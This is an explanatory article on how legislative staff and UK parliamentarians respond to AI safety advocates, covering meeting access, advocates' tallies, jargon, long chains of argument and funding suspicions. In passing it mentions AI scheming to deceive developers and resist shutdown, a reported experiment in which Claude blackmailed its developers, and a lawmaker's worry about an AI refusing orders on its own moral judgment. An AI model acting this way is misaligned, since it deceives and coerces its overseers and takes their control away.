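# How Legislative Staff and Civil Servants Describe AI Safety Lobbying

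## How staff meet outside groups, and how their opinions become public

AI safety lobbying is the effort to persuade legislatures and governments that advanced artificial intelligence could do severe or catastrophic harm, and that they should act before it does. The most extreme concern is extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Insiders often say "x-risk," short for existential risk, which also covers other permanent catastrophes. The argument usually relies on the ideas of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

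AI safety advocates lobby or brief government mainly about these risks. They usually meet staffers, who are paid aides in a legislator's office or on a committee. They also meet officials, who work in the executive branch as career civil servants or political appointees. Many advocates come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using reasoning and evidence, and that supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety work. Others come from the rationalist community around the internet forum LessWrong, whose members first developed many of the arguments about AI risk. Several of the most detailed accounts of meetings with staff appeared on these movements' forums, so their first readers were sympathizers and sometimes donors.

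Five organizations account for most of the visits on record:

- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is an American nonprofit that published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 placing extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which four volunteers launched in June 2023, lobbied Congress for binding safety laws.
- ControlAI briefs legislators, above all in the UK, and wants governments to prohibit superintelligence.
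- PauseAI US brings volunteers to Washington to ask for a treaty that would halt work on frontier AI, the most advanced systems.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit older than the others, argues for an international halt as well.

Contact between such groups and legislators is recent. In spring 2023 Akash Wasil, who was working on policy projects at the Center for AI Safety, asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance whether he should talk to congressional offices. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer about anything, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go. He still held 50 to 70 meetings in May and June, and described them later that year in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a written conversation with the LessWrong user hath.

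### Who takes the meeting in Congress

On a first visit, an outside group usually meets legislative staff rather than the member of Congress. Legislative correspondents, who are among the most junior, answer constituents' mail, but Leadership Connect's career guide *How to Climb the Hill* notes that they also sit in on advocacy briefings that most outsiders would expect someone senior to handle. Each legislative assistant covers a set of issues and, according to Heritage Action's *Meet your Member of Congress Staff*, tracks the bills, recommends votes and prepares the member for hearings. The legislative director oversees the whole portfolio, and the chief of staff is the most senior aide.

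How senior a person a visitor meets depends partly on who the office thinks is coming. Kalla and Broockman tested this with a field experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). In the summer of 2013, a liberal group, CREDO Action, emailed the schedulers of 191 House offices, all of one party, and asked for a half-hour meeting in the district office to discuss a bill banning a chemical. The emails differed by a few words. A random third described the visitors as campaign donors, and the rest as constituents.

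| Who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other district staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| Nobody | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Mentioning donors more than tripled the share of groups that met a legislative director or anyone higher, from 5.5% to 18.8%. If the wording had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. The odds of getting any meeting at all barely changed. Among constituents not identified as donors who got a meeting, about seven in eight saw a legislative assistant, a district director or someone more junior.

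AI safety groups asked for different meetings, mostly in Washington and on a subject in the news, so the percentages do not apply to them, but the pattern does. Wasil mostly saw legislative assistants and correspondents, plus a few legislative directors. He had no donors to mention and, as a visitor from a national nonprofit, no voters either, which is a real handicap. Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do's and Don'ts* (2014) describes an anonymous survey in which one House scheduler called the presence of a constituent the office's "number one factor" in granting a meeting. PauseAI US works with that rule by having the volunteer who lives in the district lead the conversation on its lobbying days.

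Someone told Wasil that each congressional office is its own start-up, and he came to think that even an intern or fellow can have a good deal of influence if the boss trusts them on a subject. But a visitor usually cannot tell which junior aides have that trust.

Wasil describes the typical staffer as having a hundred priorities and knowing that AI was important, but not having been able to read up on it. That staffer was delighted to meet someone who would answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is or how many companies build the most advanced ones. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, describes meeting each contact for 30 minutes about once a quarter. He often had to start with the basics. In a later post, he recalled that in December 2024 at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers,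 and that in April 2025 a district office director asked for materials explaining what a data center is.

Congress's shortage of AI knowledge has outlasted the first rush of interest. Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation on the aides who come to him for help, whose only instruction is that the boss wants to do something on AI. Hammond's organization runs a training fellowship for such people, so he has a stake in the claim that the gap exists, though nobody in the record disputes it.

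Staff mostly want material from visitors that they can use right away. One chief of staff told the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how Congress works, that the office has to write a memo for the boss before every meeting. The foundation's president retold this in Roll Call's *Do's and Don'ts for Successful Fly-Ins* (2013) and urged groups to send their papers ahead of time. Staff also prefer short documents. In the survey behind the foundation's *Face to Face*, 94% of House chiefs of staff found a summary of one or two pages helpful, while 18% said the same of a document of five pages or more. The policy paper Wasil was helping to write during the trip ran to more than 20 pages, and he later wished it had been much shorter. About halfway through his meetings, he began bringing a printed one-page summary of its ideas. Many staffers also asked him for draft legislation.

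Staff want local detail too. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017) found that 91% of staffers said information about a bill's effect on their district or state would help them, and 9% said they received it frequently. Arguments about the fate of humanity as a whole are hard to translate into effects on a single district.

ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that industry lobbyists got plenty of time to teach members and staff about AI, with slides and briefing papers, because universities and nonprofits struggled to keep up with the technology. Meta alone spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer. The Center for AI Policy, by comparison, had about six full-time staff.

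### Smaller offices in Britain

A member of the US House may employ up to 18 permanent staff, far more than UK legislators have. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reports that an MP has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and a member of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislature has two to four. Members of the House of Lords often have fewer, and some have none. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, found that staff were slightly more familiar with AI than the legislators they worked for, but few knew the wider debate, which they attributed to a lack of time.

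British parliamentarians tend to attend briefings themselves because they have so few staff to send instead. In a follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were with staff alone.

American advocates met staffers and had to guess at the member's view, whereas ControlAI met members. Its account mainly describes how elected and appointed legislators reacted, rather than their aides, so anyone who uses the British results to measure staff opinion is relying on the 14.

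### Staff in their own words, and in the press

Opinions about AI safety advocates become public in three ways. Staffers sometimes speak for themselves, usually after leaving their jobs. Journalists quote staffers or legislators. Most of the record comes from advocates, who write down what they heard in meetings.

First-hand testimony would be the most useful evidence, and two former Senate aides seem well placed to give it. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, in 2023 and 2024. Serena Booth, a computer scientist now at Brown University, worked for the Democratic side of the Senate Banking Committee. Both came to the Senate in the same group of AI fellows, when safety groups were starting to lobby Congress.

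Wagstaff speaks favorably of outside advice in general. In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2025) calls Congress "hungry for technical expertise" and says that 36 science fellows were available for about 90 openings. Part of the job was to meet constituents, companies and federal agencies and note their concerns; the list of visitors does not include advocacy groups of any kind. In a later version of the talk, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) tells scientists to write a one-page brief, deliver it in person if they can, and say which AI issues are overlooked or overhyped. The 2025 talk lists nine AI topics that Congress worries about. Safety comes first, but extinction is not on the list. The closest reference is to one of the Senate's nine closed forums on AI in 2023, which dealt with "risks and doomsday scenarios."

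Wagstaff describes how offices turn down an AI proposal. The proposal was a mild one, a bill on consumer AI literacy, and Wagstaff was looking for a Republican to co-lead it. One office pointed out that Kelly did not sit on the Commerce Committee, another was focused on a different AI topic, and another asked whether the bill could cost nothing. In the refusals shown in the slides, no office said the idea was wrong. A staffer who tells an advocate "not now" may likewise have reasons other than disagreement with the idea.

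Booth says even less about visitors in *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, which aims to correct the belief that nobody regulates AI in the United States. Booth's main example is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which requires lenders to explain why they refused a loan. Booth reads this as effectively ruling out lending decisions based on opaque deep-learning systems. Booth proposes remedies in consumer protection, data protection and the powers of financial regulators. Wagstaff's slides mention a later paper by Booth whose title presents strong consumer protection as a defense for AI safety. This suggests that "safety" meant something rather different in the Banking Committee from what it means at MIRI.

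Neither former aide criticizes or praises AI safety groups. I would be easy to over-read that silence.

Both were talking to fellow researchers about how Congress works, and a former aide has little to gain from criticizing people who once visited the office.

Press reports have a different weakness, which is that congressional aides rarely speak on the record, so the named quotations tend to come from members. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a Politico report, mentions for instance that Representative Ted Lieu had said he was "freaked out" by frontier systems. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a reporter built a database of members' public statements and bills, and *What Washington Says About AGI* similarly scores members' stated views. Neither covers what aides thought of the people who came to talk to them about AI.

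No systematic survey of staff views of AI safety advocates appears to exist. The closest thing is a CNCT Capitol Pulse poll, whose questions covered policy but not lobbyists. In it, 57% of congressional aides favored a combination of federal and state AI rules. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports the result without a sample size, and the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid for AI* (2026) puts the number of Capitol Hill aides at about 12,000. A proper survey would also be hard to do. The Congressional Management Foundation invited more than 2,700 senior staffers to take part in its *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) and got 138 responses, about 5%.

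### What the advocates counted

The remaining sources are the advocates' own accounts. Wasil's is the most useful on staff because he met almost entirely with staff and gives numbers that are unflattering to him.

About 10% of the offices he met told him that their member was very interested and was considering introducing AI legislation or playing a core part in someone else's. That would be five to seven offices if each of his 50 to 70 meetings was with a different office. He also estimated that about four staffers, equal to 6% to 8% of the number of meetings, both cared a lot about extinction risk and were in a position to help move a bill. One worked for a Republican and three for Democrats, far too few to compare the parties.

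The 10% figure measures interest in AI legislation, which could mean deepfakes or competition with China, so only the four staffers are evidence of views about extinction. Wasil found a larger group between these two that was genuinely concerned but entirely passive. They were glad that someone was thinking about the problem but did not expect to work on it themselves. He thought most of the trip's value came from finding the few allies.

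Both figures are probably too high for Congress as a whole. Wasil found his contacts by mass-emailing technology policy staffers, and those who replied already had some interest. He does not say how many did not reply, or which committees his contacts' bosses sat on. One commenter, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, criticized the missing committee information, arguing that the least powerful members are the easiest to meet and that their aides meet as many people as possible to appear influential.

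The staffers' reactions are also limited as evidence because Wasil spoke to them mainly about global security risks. He mentioned loss of control and superintelligence only as items in a longer list, and later wished he had stressed them more. The staff he describes as surprisingly open-minded were therefore responding to a softened version of the case. He also met them in the first months after GPT-4, when few offices had settled views. By the time of the NOTUS article, opinions about AI in Congress largely followed party lines.

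A later version of the page, signed Orpheus and hath, drops the party split and several references to effective altruists. In the original, Wasil remarks that it is "a very EA thing" to hear of an existential risk and conclude that one should consider working on it. The later version describes this as rare instead. The numbers of meetings and allies are the same in both versions.

The Center for AI Policy worked on a larger scale. Green-Lowe reports 406 congressional meetings in less than two years and says the group regularly saw most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers. That is an average of between 50 and 60 meetings a quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members, so the claim holds only if most offices had nobody who really handled AI, which may well be true. Green-Lowe also had a strong reason to put the meetings in their best light, because he was writing to raise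 money and warned that the group would close within 30 days without it. He acknowledges that even the most unwelcome advocacy group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior correspondent, because humoring such people is easier than offending them. A count of meetings therefore shows little beyond the group's effort.

ControlAI's numbers are the most carefully laid out. Of the 140 briefings García Martínez reports, 42% were with members of the Commons, 35% with members of the Lords and 22% with members of the devolved legislatures. Usually two people from ControlAI attended. But García Martínez works for the campaign whose success the post describes, and the sample includes only people who agreed to a briefing. The many who never answered an email might have had a less friendly opinion.

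The PauseAI US lobbying days of 2026 show the volunteers' side. The organizers scheduled meetings for at least 60 people during PauseCon, a conference in Washington. One participant, a MIRI employee who came in a personal capacity, met with staff from four offices, all Democratic. Nobody was available at a fifth. The group had expected to meet the member of Congress at one of the four, but the member was delayed by a vote and only stopped by to say hello. Four meetings cannot show much about Congress, but they give a fair idea of a volunteer's two days there.

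### Politeness and tangible signals

All of these accounts rely on the visitor's own judgment of the meeting, and staffers have every reason to be nice to visitors. Wasil says that staffers are supposed to be kind and will never tell a guest "I thought you were an idiot." García Martínez, whose post links to Wasil's and may have drawn on it, makes the same point in similar words about British parliamentarians and their aides. The PauseCon participant found staffers hard to read and observed that making people feel heard is part of their job.

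This problem is much older than AI lobbying. In 2013 the president of the Congressional Management Foundation warned grassroots groups in Roll Call that members of Congress would not tell them if they had done something dumb. He also repeated a Senate legislative director's story about a visitor who failed to get a commitment and then brought up the group's campaign contribution. The aide left the room. The senator came in, threw the visitors out and promised to return the check, and more than ten years later the group had still not been allowed back. Staff have occasionally been rude to AI safety advocates too. Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur turned campaigner, told the PauseCon volunteers about a staffer who asked whether he was one of the idiots who wanted China to win. Because such reactions are rare, a pleasant meeting is weak evidence that the visitors made a good impression.

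Wasil and García Martínez both look for tangible signals, meaning things an office does after a meeting rather than polite words. Bored and impressed staffers both say thank you, so a visitor can't learn anything from the thanks. An introduction to a colleague is more informative because the staffer risks some credibility with that colleague if the visitor turns out to be a crank. Similarly, an office that sends out an unpublished draft risks a leak, and a member who signs a public statement risks criticism from voters and opponents.

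By this test, Wasil did reasonably well with a minority of his contacts. Some introduced him to colleagues, some sent him work their offices were drafting, and a few introduced him to members of Congress, two in total. Green-Lowe has stronger evidence. Three offices accepted the center's edits to their bills, and three named the group in press releases about bills it had endorsed. The press releases are public, but the edits are harder to check because he withholds the names of the offices, citing Washington etiquette, and none of the edited bills passed. ControlAI relies chiefly on legislators' public signatures. These are easy to verify, but they record the legislator's decision, and an aide may have advised against it.

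Advocates can read too much into weaker signs of interest. When two staffers attended a PauseCon meeting instead of one, the participant hoped it meant they were intrigued, but the second might have been there to learn the job. Colleagues left another meeting with a possible lead on two more offices, which would be a better sign if the lead proved useful.

Even a strong signal, such as an office sharing a draft with an advocacy group, may not mean that the office agrees with the group. The office may simply want a free technical review from people who know the subject. Staff can respect the group's competence without believing its claims about extinction.

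## Unfamiliar words and long chains of argument

Staffers can't judge an argument they can't follow. The LessWrong members who first made the case about AI risk wrote long posts for readers who shared their vocabulary, could click through to earlier posts and could take as long as they liked. A staffer has half an hour to understand the argument and then has to brief a boss on it.

### How an explanation breaks down in half an hour

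Nobody has published a transcript of a meeting that failed for this reason, so the following sequence is a reconstruction. It draws mostly on García Martínez's advice on pitching, which covers what tends to confuse British parliamentarians and their staff.

García Martínez lists "AGI", "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" as likely sources of confusion. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, though even specialists disagree about what qualifies. Jailbreaking means tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, but listeners who know the word may know it from unlocking iPhones. Suppose an advocate opens by saying that frontier labs are racing to AGI and that anyone can jailbreak their models. A staffer who doesn't know the terms can either interrupt to ask what three of them mean or nod along without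 understanding.

García Martínez warns advocates against raising scheming, in which an AI system hides its behavior from its developers to pursue some other aim, before explaining how AI systems work. Developers train these systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out their behavior, and cannot simply look inside to see what the systems have learned. Most people assume that software does what a programmer wrote. On that assumption, a scheming system was either programmed to scheme or has a bug that an engineer could find and fix, and neither sounds like a threat to humanity. In the follow-up post, García Martínez recalls that parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown. The post also quotes Jason Green-Lowe on a February 2025 meeting between the Center for AI Policy and a US Representative who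 did not know that large language models are hard for humans to interpret.

A staffer might ask why a computer would want to deceive anyone. An advocate who learned the subject on the forums might answer with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. That may well be correct, but it supports one unfamiliar claim with another, more general one. García Martínez gives a shorter example. An advocate says that AI poses an extinction risk, and the listener asks, "How so?" The advocate, a stranger from a campaign group, then has to prove the claim, and talk of AI escaping containment seems to come out of nowhere.

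The last problem is that a dense argument may persuade someone in a meeting but be forgotten soon afterwards. The advocate, who remembers a friendly meeting, may not realize this. García Martínez points out that parliamentarians who support a campaign have to explain why in their own words, and "a compelling pitch from nice people" isn't a good enough reason. The problem is worse in Washington, where what a member of Congress hears about superintelligence is usually what an aide remembered and put in a memo.

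### Inferential distance

LessWrong calls this problem "inferential distance." LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines it as the number of steps or concepts one person has to share with another before the point can get across. The idea comes from *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), by MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky, and García Martínez quotes it to introduce ControlAI's advice on pitching. So the community whose arguments outsiders found hard to follow had identified the difficulty some 16 years before its members began visiting congressional offices in any number.

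Yudkowsky's explanation is that people evolved in bands of at most 200, without writing, where everybody had the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is. As a result, he argues, people expect any sensible claim to be about one step away from what everyone knows. When an explanation fails, the explainer typically goes back one step when two or more are needed.

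Yudkowsky's main example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This works on a physicist, who has learned to value simple theories. Someone without that training finds the remark mildly interesting and mistakes the biologist's obvious confidence for infatuation with a pet theory. The biologist then decides that nonscientists are idiots. Yudkowsky offers no experimental evidence for his evolutionary story, but his practical advice to start from what the audience already accepts does not depend on it.

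The example also suggests that skipping a step can do more harm than losing the argument, because a staffer who hears a startling claim made with great confidence and no visible support will think less of the speaker. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues in a comment on a LessWrong post that listeners who hear a contentious claim presented as obvious will also wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots. He recommends saying openly which claims are easier to accept, and he treats "AI is a huge deal" as an easier one than "the AI might want to take our stuff."

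### What listeners already believed

How much explanation listeners need depends on what they already know about AI. García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians in the first 70 or so briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT for basic tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez says that view was relatively common.

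The conclusion was also fair, given the staffer's own experience. Chatbots have improved a great deal since those briefings ended in May 2025, but a better recipe would not have closed the gap. Parliamentarians who had asked ChatGPT for a speech in their own style were often surprised by the result, but García Martínez did not think they had grasped what was coming. García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch.

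Some of the beliefs that kept people from accepting the argument had nothing to do with technology. After hearing about the risks, one parliamentarian replied that if a company was building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it, because that is what boards are for. Explaining more about neural networks would not have changed this belief. García Martínez recommends asking questions until such a belief emerges, then testing it gently, for instance by asking whether boards always prevent harm. According to García Martínez, most people quickly see that they do not.

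Ready-made answers are riskier. Torres (2026) used material from ControlAI and PauseAI to make the *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a one-page card for people meeting American legislators. Its reply to the point about boards is that OpenAI's board tried to slow down and lost within days. The board did remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and did lose, but it said it removed him because he had not been consistently candid with it. A staffer who remembers the episode could challenge a volunteer who repeats the card's reply.

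Another common misconception is that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. García Martínez answers that a system may simply work out, correctly, that a different strategy from the one its developer intended would better serve its long-term goals. This is clear enough, but it assumes that the system has long-term goals, which is one more step for the listener to accept.

### An illustration with six steps

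A long argument can fail even with a listener who finds every part of it likely, because the doubts about each part compound. The following example is invented, and no account describes a staffer reasoning this way. Suppose the case for a new law has six steps, and the listener gives each an 80% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The last column shows the same calculation for an advocate who is 95% sure of each step.

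| Step | Listener's running total | Advocate's running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will build superintelligence | 80% | 95% |
| They will do it soon enough to concern today's legislators | 64% | 90% |
| It will have aims that its developers did not intend | 51% | 86% |
| People will be unable to correct or stop it | 41% | 81% |
| The companies will not hold back on their own | 33% | 77% |
| A law could make a difference | 26% | 74% |

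By the fourth step, the listener thinks the argument is more likely wrong than right, without having rejected any single step. The two people differ by 15 points on each step and by almost 50 at the end, so they could talk for half an hour without finding a real disagreement. Actual listeners tend to get stuck in one place. The staffer with the chicken recipes would have stopped at the first row, and the believer in boards at the fifth. García Martínez also met people who doubted the sixth. They asked how governments that could not even get videos of suicides off the internet would manage something this powerful.

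The steps are not independent, so the 26% should not be taken as an estimate. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of each step given that the earlier ones are true. Someone who accepts that developers will build a system more capable than any human, with aims nobody intended, should find it easier to believe that people could not stop it. If the first step stays at 80% and each later one rises to 95% once the listener accepts the earlier ones, the total is 62%.

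One step can also make another less likely, which weakens the argument. If superintelligence arrives very soon, for example, a legislature that takes years to pass a bill is less likely to help. A listener who knows only that each step has an 80% chance could, without contradicting themselves, give the whole argument any probability from 0% to 80%. Even if a step is false, AI could still lead to disaster in some other way, such as a terrorist using it to design a pathogen.

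The lesson for advocates is to use arguments with fewer premises. García Martínez often compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft. This argument has two premises: AI is comparable to other high-risk industries, and those industries must meet strict safety standards, so AI should too. Anyone who disagrees has to say which premise is wrong. But much of the difficulty then lies in showing that AI is comparable, and García Martínez notes that the conversation can drift into a discussion of bridges.

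### Percentages and tiny chances

People in the rationalist community like to compare their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Nate Soares (2025), the president of MIRI, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that disputes between people who say 25% and people who say 90% spill over into meetings with politicians. He imagines an elected official asking how bad things look and an advocate, still thinking about the dispute, giving a heavily hedged answer. The official then misses what both camps agree on, that companies are recklessly trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

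Shlegeris, commenting on the same post, doubted that this happens much. He thought a bigger problem for the message was that so many people who worry about AI safety work at AI companies. Another commenter, who sided with the 25% estimate, objected that the number matters for policy. At 25%, many possible futures turn out worse if a movement to stop AI succeeds in the wrong way, so this commenter could not honestly tell people just to stop. What Soares describes could easily happen, but nobody in the exchange cited a staffer who had been put off by a percentage, and he and his critics were mostly comparing impressions of each other.

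Refusing to give numbers would not solve the problem either, because critics ask for them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the White House science office, told Politico that it was important to ask what these claims were based on, how likely they were to come true and how certain anyone was. On the Effective Altruism Forum, in the thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a commenter replied that effective altruists had written a lot on each of those questions, as a few minutes of searching would show. That doesn't answer someone with a hundred other priorities, so whoever brings the claim to an office also has to bring a two-sentence summary of that writing.

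Torres's card makes a good comparison with flying, which is that you don't board a plane if there is a 10% chance it will crash. The comparison works without an exact probability, and anybody can repeat it. But the card also tells volunteers that experts disagree only about when the risk will come and how large it is, within a range of 10% to 50%, and that "even the floor is 10%." This is wrong, because commenters on Soares's post mention informed skeptics who put the risk at around 1% or lower, and a staffer may have met one.

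The "small chance, huge stakes" argument has the opposite fault of making the danger sound negligible. On this argument, even a tiny probability of extinction deserves attention because so much would be lost. A 1-in-100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people means an average of 80,000 deaths, which is more than enough to justify a new law. A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging shows the weakness of this reasoning. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If the promised reward is large enough, the arithmetic favors handing over the wallet however unlikely the stranger is to deliver, but sensible people still refuse.

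One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* quotes the researcher Jeremy Gillen as saying that most people hear such appeals fairly regularly and have developed rules of thumb for ignoring them. The commenter's evidence came from Substack comments, where many people believed that effective altruists relied on this argument and thought worse of them for it. Those readers were not staffers, but a congressional office probably hears more warnings about unlikely disasters than the average Substack reader.

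Soares thinks the tiny-chance argument does a lot of damage, partly because most people who use it do not believe it. Someone who considers the danger substantial but calls it small to sound moderate gives the listener a reason to move on to something else. Advocates disagree about how strongly to state the danger, but few defend the tiny-chance argument.

### Shorter and plainer explanations

The main change advocates describe is replacing technical terms with plain descriptions of what the terms refer to. ControlAI's favorite example is "AI is grown, not built", which García Martínez takes from *The Compendium*, a 2024 work by Connor Leahy and others. Engineers write ordinary software line by line and need to understand broadly how it works. AI developers feed data to a neural network, which picks up patterns from it, and inspecting the network afterwards reveals little about how it works.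 The phrase supplies the premise that was missing from the meeting described above.

The phrase also has the advantage that people in the industry agree with it. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, attributes almost the same wording to his co-founder Chris Olah and compares training an AI system to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. Developers set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that emerges. Amodei also traces many of the risks of AI to this opacity. A skeptical staffer who asks an Anthropic lobbyist about the phrase should therefore hear that it is roughly right. The phrase corrects the idea that an engineer could simply delete the bad behavior, but it does not show that AI is dangerous, since many things people grow are harmless.

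Short phrases lose their qualifications as people pass them on. Amodei once guessed on a podcast that "maybe" researchers now understood 3% of how AI systems work. García Martínez quotes the guess with the "maybe", but Torres's card has "Creators understand ~3%", as if someone had measured it. Torres also describes ControlAI's advice as coming from more than 140 congressional briefings, but those briefings were for British parliamentarians.

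On the card, Torres divides a 30-minute meeting into two minutes for thanks and introductions, five for the famous people who are worried, seven for the key concepts, eight for solutions, and eight for questions and the request. Seven minutes is not enough for six steps. Torres tells volunteers not to assume technical knowledge or use jargon without explaining it, and supplies stock replies to 11 objections. These replies could do harm if a nervous volunteer uses one before finding out what the staffer meant.

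Wasil's remedy was his printed one-page summary. In the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, he explains that the long paper behind it was a response to a consultation on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, and was long enough to describe a licensing system for frontier AI. A legislative assistant, unlike a civil servant collecting consultation responses, does not have to deal with 20 pages.

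ControlAI also improved its pitch by trying it on people. García Martínez keeps about 80% of it fixed and experiments with the rest, preferably in meetings with staff, who ask more questions than their bosses and say frankly what they do not understand. Even polite staffers find it much easier to admit that they didn't follow a point than to tell guests that they were boring. It is hard to say how much this helped, because García Martínez gives no figures for the pitch before and after the changes, and ControlAI's later supporters also had colleagues who had already signed.

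### Staff who wanted to know more

Staffers could be confused without being hostile. Orpheus and hath record that Wasil went to Washington half expecting people to laugh at extinction as science fiction. Instead, some staffers told him they were quite worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", after the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. When he paused after his introduction, staffers often asked for more about extinction. Others wanted to know about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. The films, which advocates try hard to avoid mentioning, had apparently already led some staffers to accept several steps of the argument. Soares also started meeting staffers in the summer of 2023, and he says their reception was a big part of why he thought the world was ready for a book on the subject.

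Some politicians already had greater concerns about AI than their visitors raised. Soares describes a dinner in late 2024 where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he or she was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, which could start in as little as three years. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that at a House hearing in 2025, Representative Neal Dunn brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had blackmailed its developers, and Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about the risks of AI that automates AI research. Since aides prepare members for hearings, these questions probably reflect what some staff had learned too.

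*What Washington Says About AGI*, published in January 2026, concluded that awareness of AGI was not widespread in Congress. It found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, though some of them may know a lot about AI without discussing it.

When members talk about AI among themselves, they tend to start with something specific. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Min, describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 that took an existential turn. The worries it lists include federal workers giving sensitive government data to chatbots and people using AI to make pornography of someone else. Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, was concerned that an AI system might keep US forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion of its own. An advocate could connect McGuire's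 concern to loss of control without a long chain of argument.

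## Suspicions about motives and money

A staffer who follows an AI safety advocate's argument may still wonder why the advocate is making it. Critics have suggested four answers since 2023: AI safety advocates are zealots, they serve the leading AI companies, they distract Congress from harms that AI already does, or they front for a network of Democratic donors. These suspicions don't fit together well, since someone convinced that superintelligence will kill everybody seems unlikely to serve a company trying to build it. But critics often voice several at once, and answering one does little to address the others. For example, proof that a group takes no company money won't reassure a staffer who thinks the group ignores racial bias.

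### Fellows inside the offices

Brendan Bordelon, who covers tech lobbying for Politico, brought most of these suspicions to a wide Washington readership in late 2023. A LessWrong user started a *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* to track the Politico series.

Bordelon reported in an October article that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technical people for policy jobs. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is the main funder of both effective altruism and AI safety work.

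*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter (Lazzaro, 2023), repeats the list of placements. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's top lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just announced a plan to license AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

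These fellows worked on an office's staff for a year or two rather than visiting it as lobbyists, so an AI safety advocate could in principle meet with an aide whose salary came from the same foundation as the advocate's. Lazzaro calls this covert influence but explains that it was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay such salaries. "Covert" is too strong, since Horizon had announced that summer that its fellows were starting work in agencies and congressional offices.

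Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism a month later in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, after which they and the host offices choose each other and agree on what the fellow will work on. Zwetsloot said that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. Open Philanthropy had incubated the program and given it almost $3 million, but Zwetsloot described the relationship as hands-off and the foundation as one funder among several.

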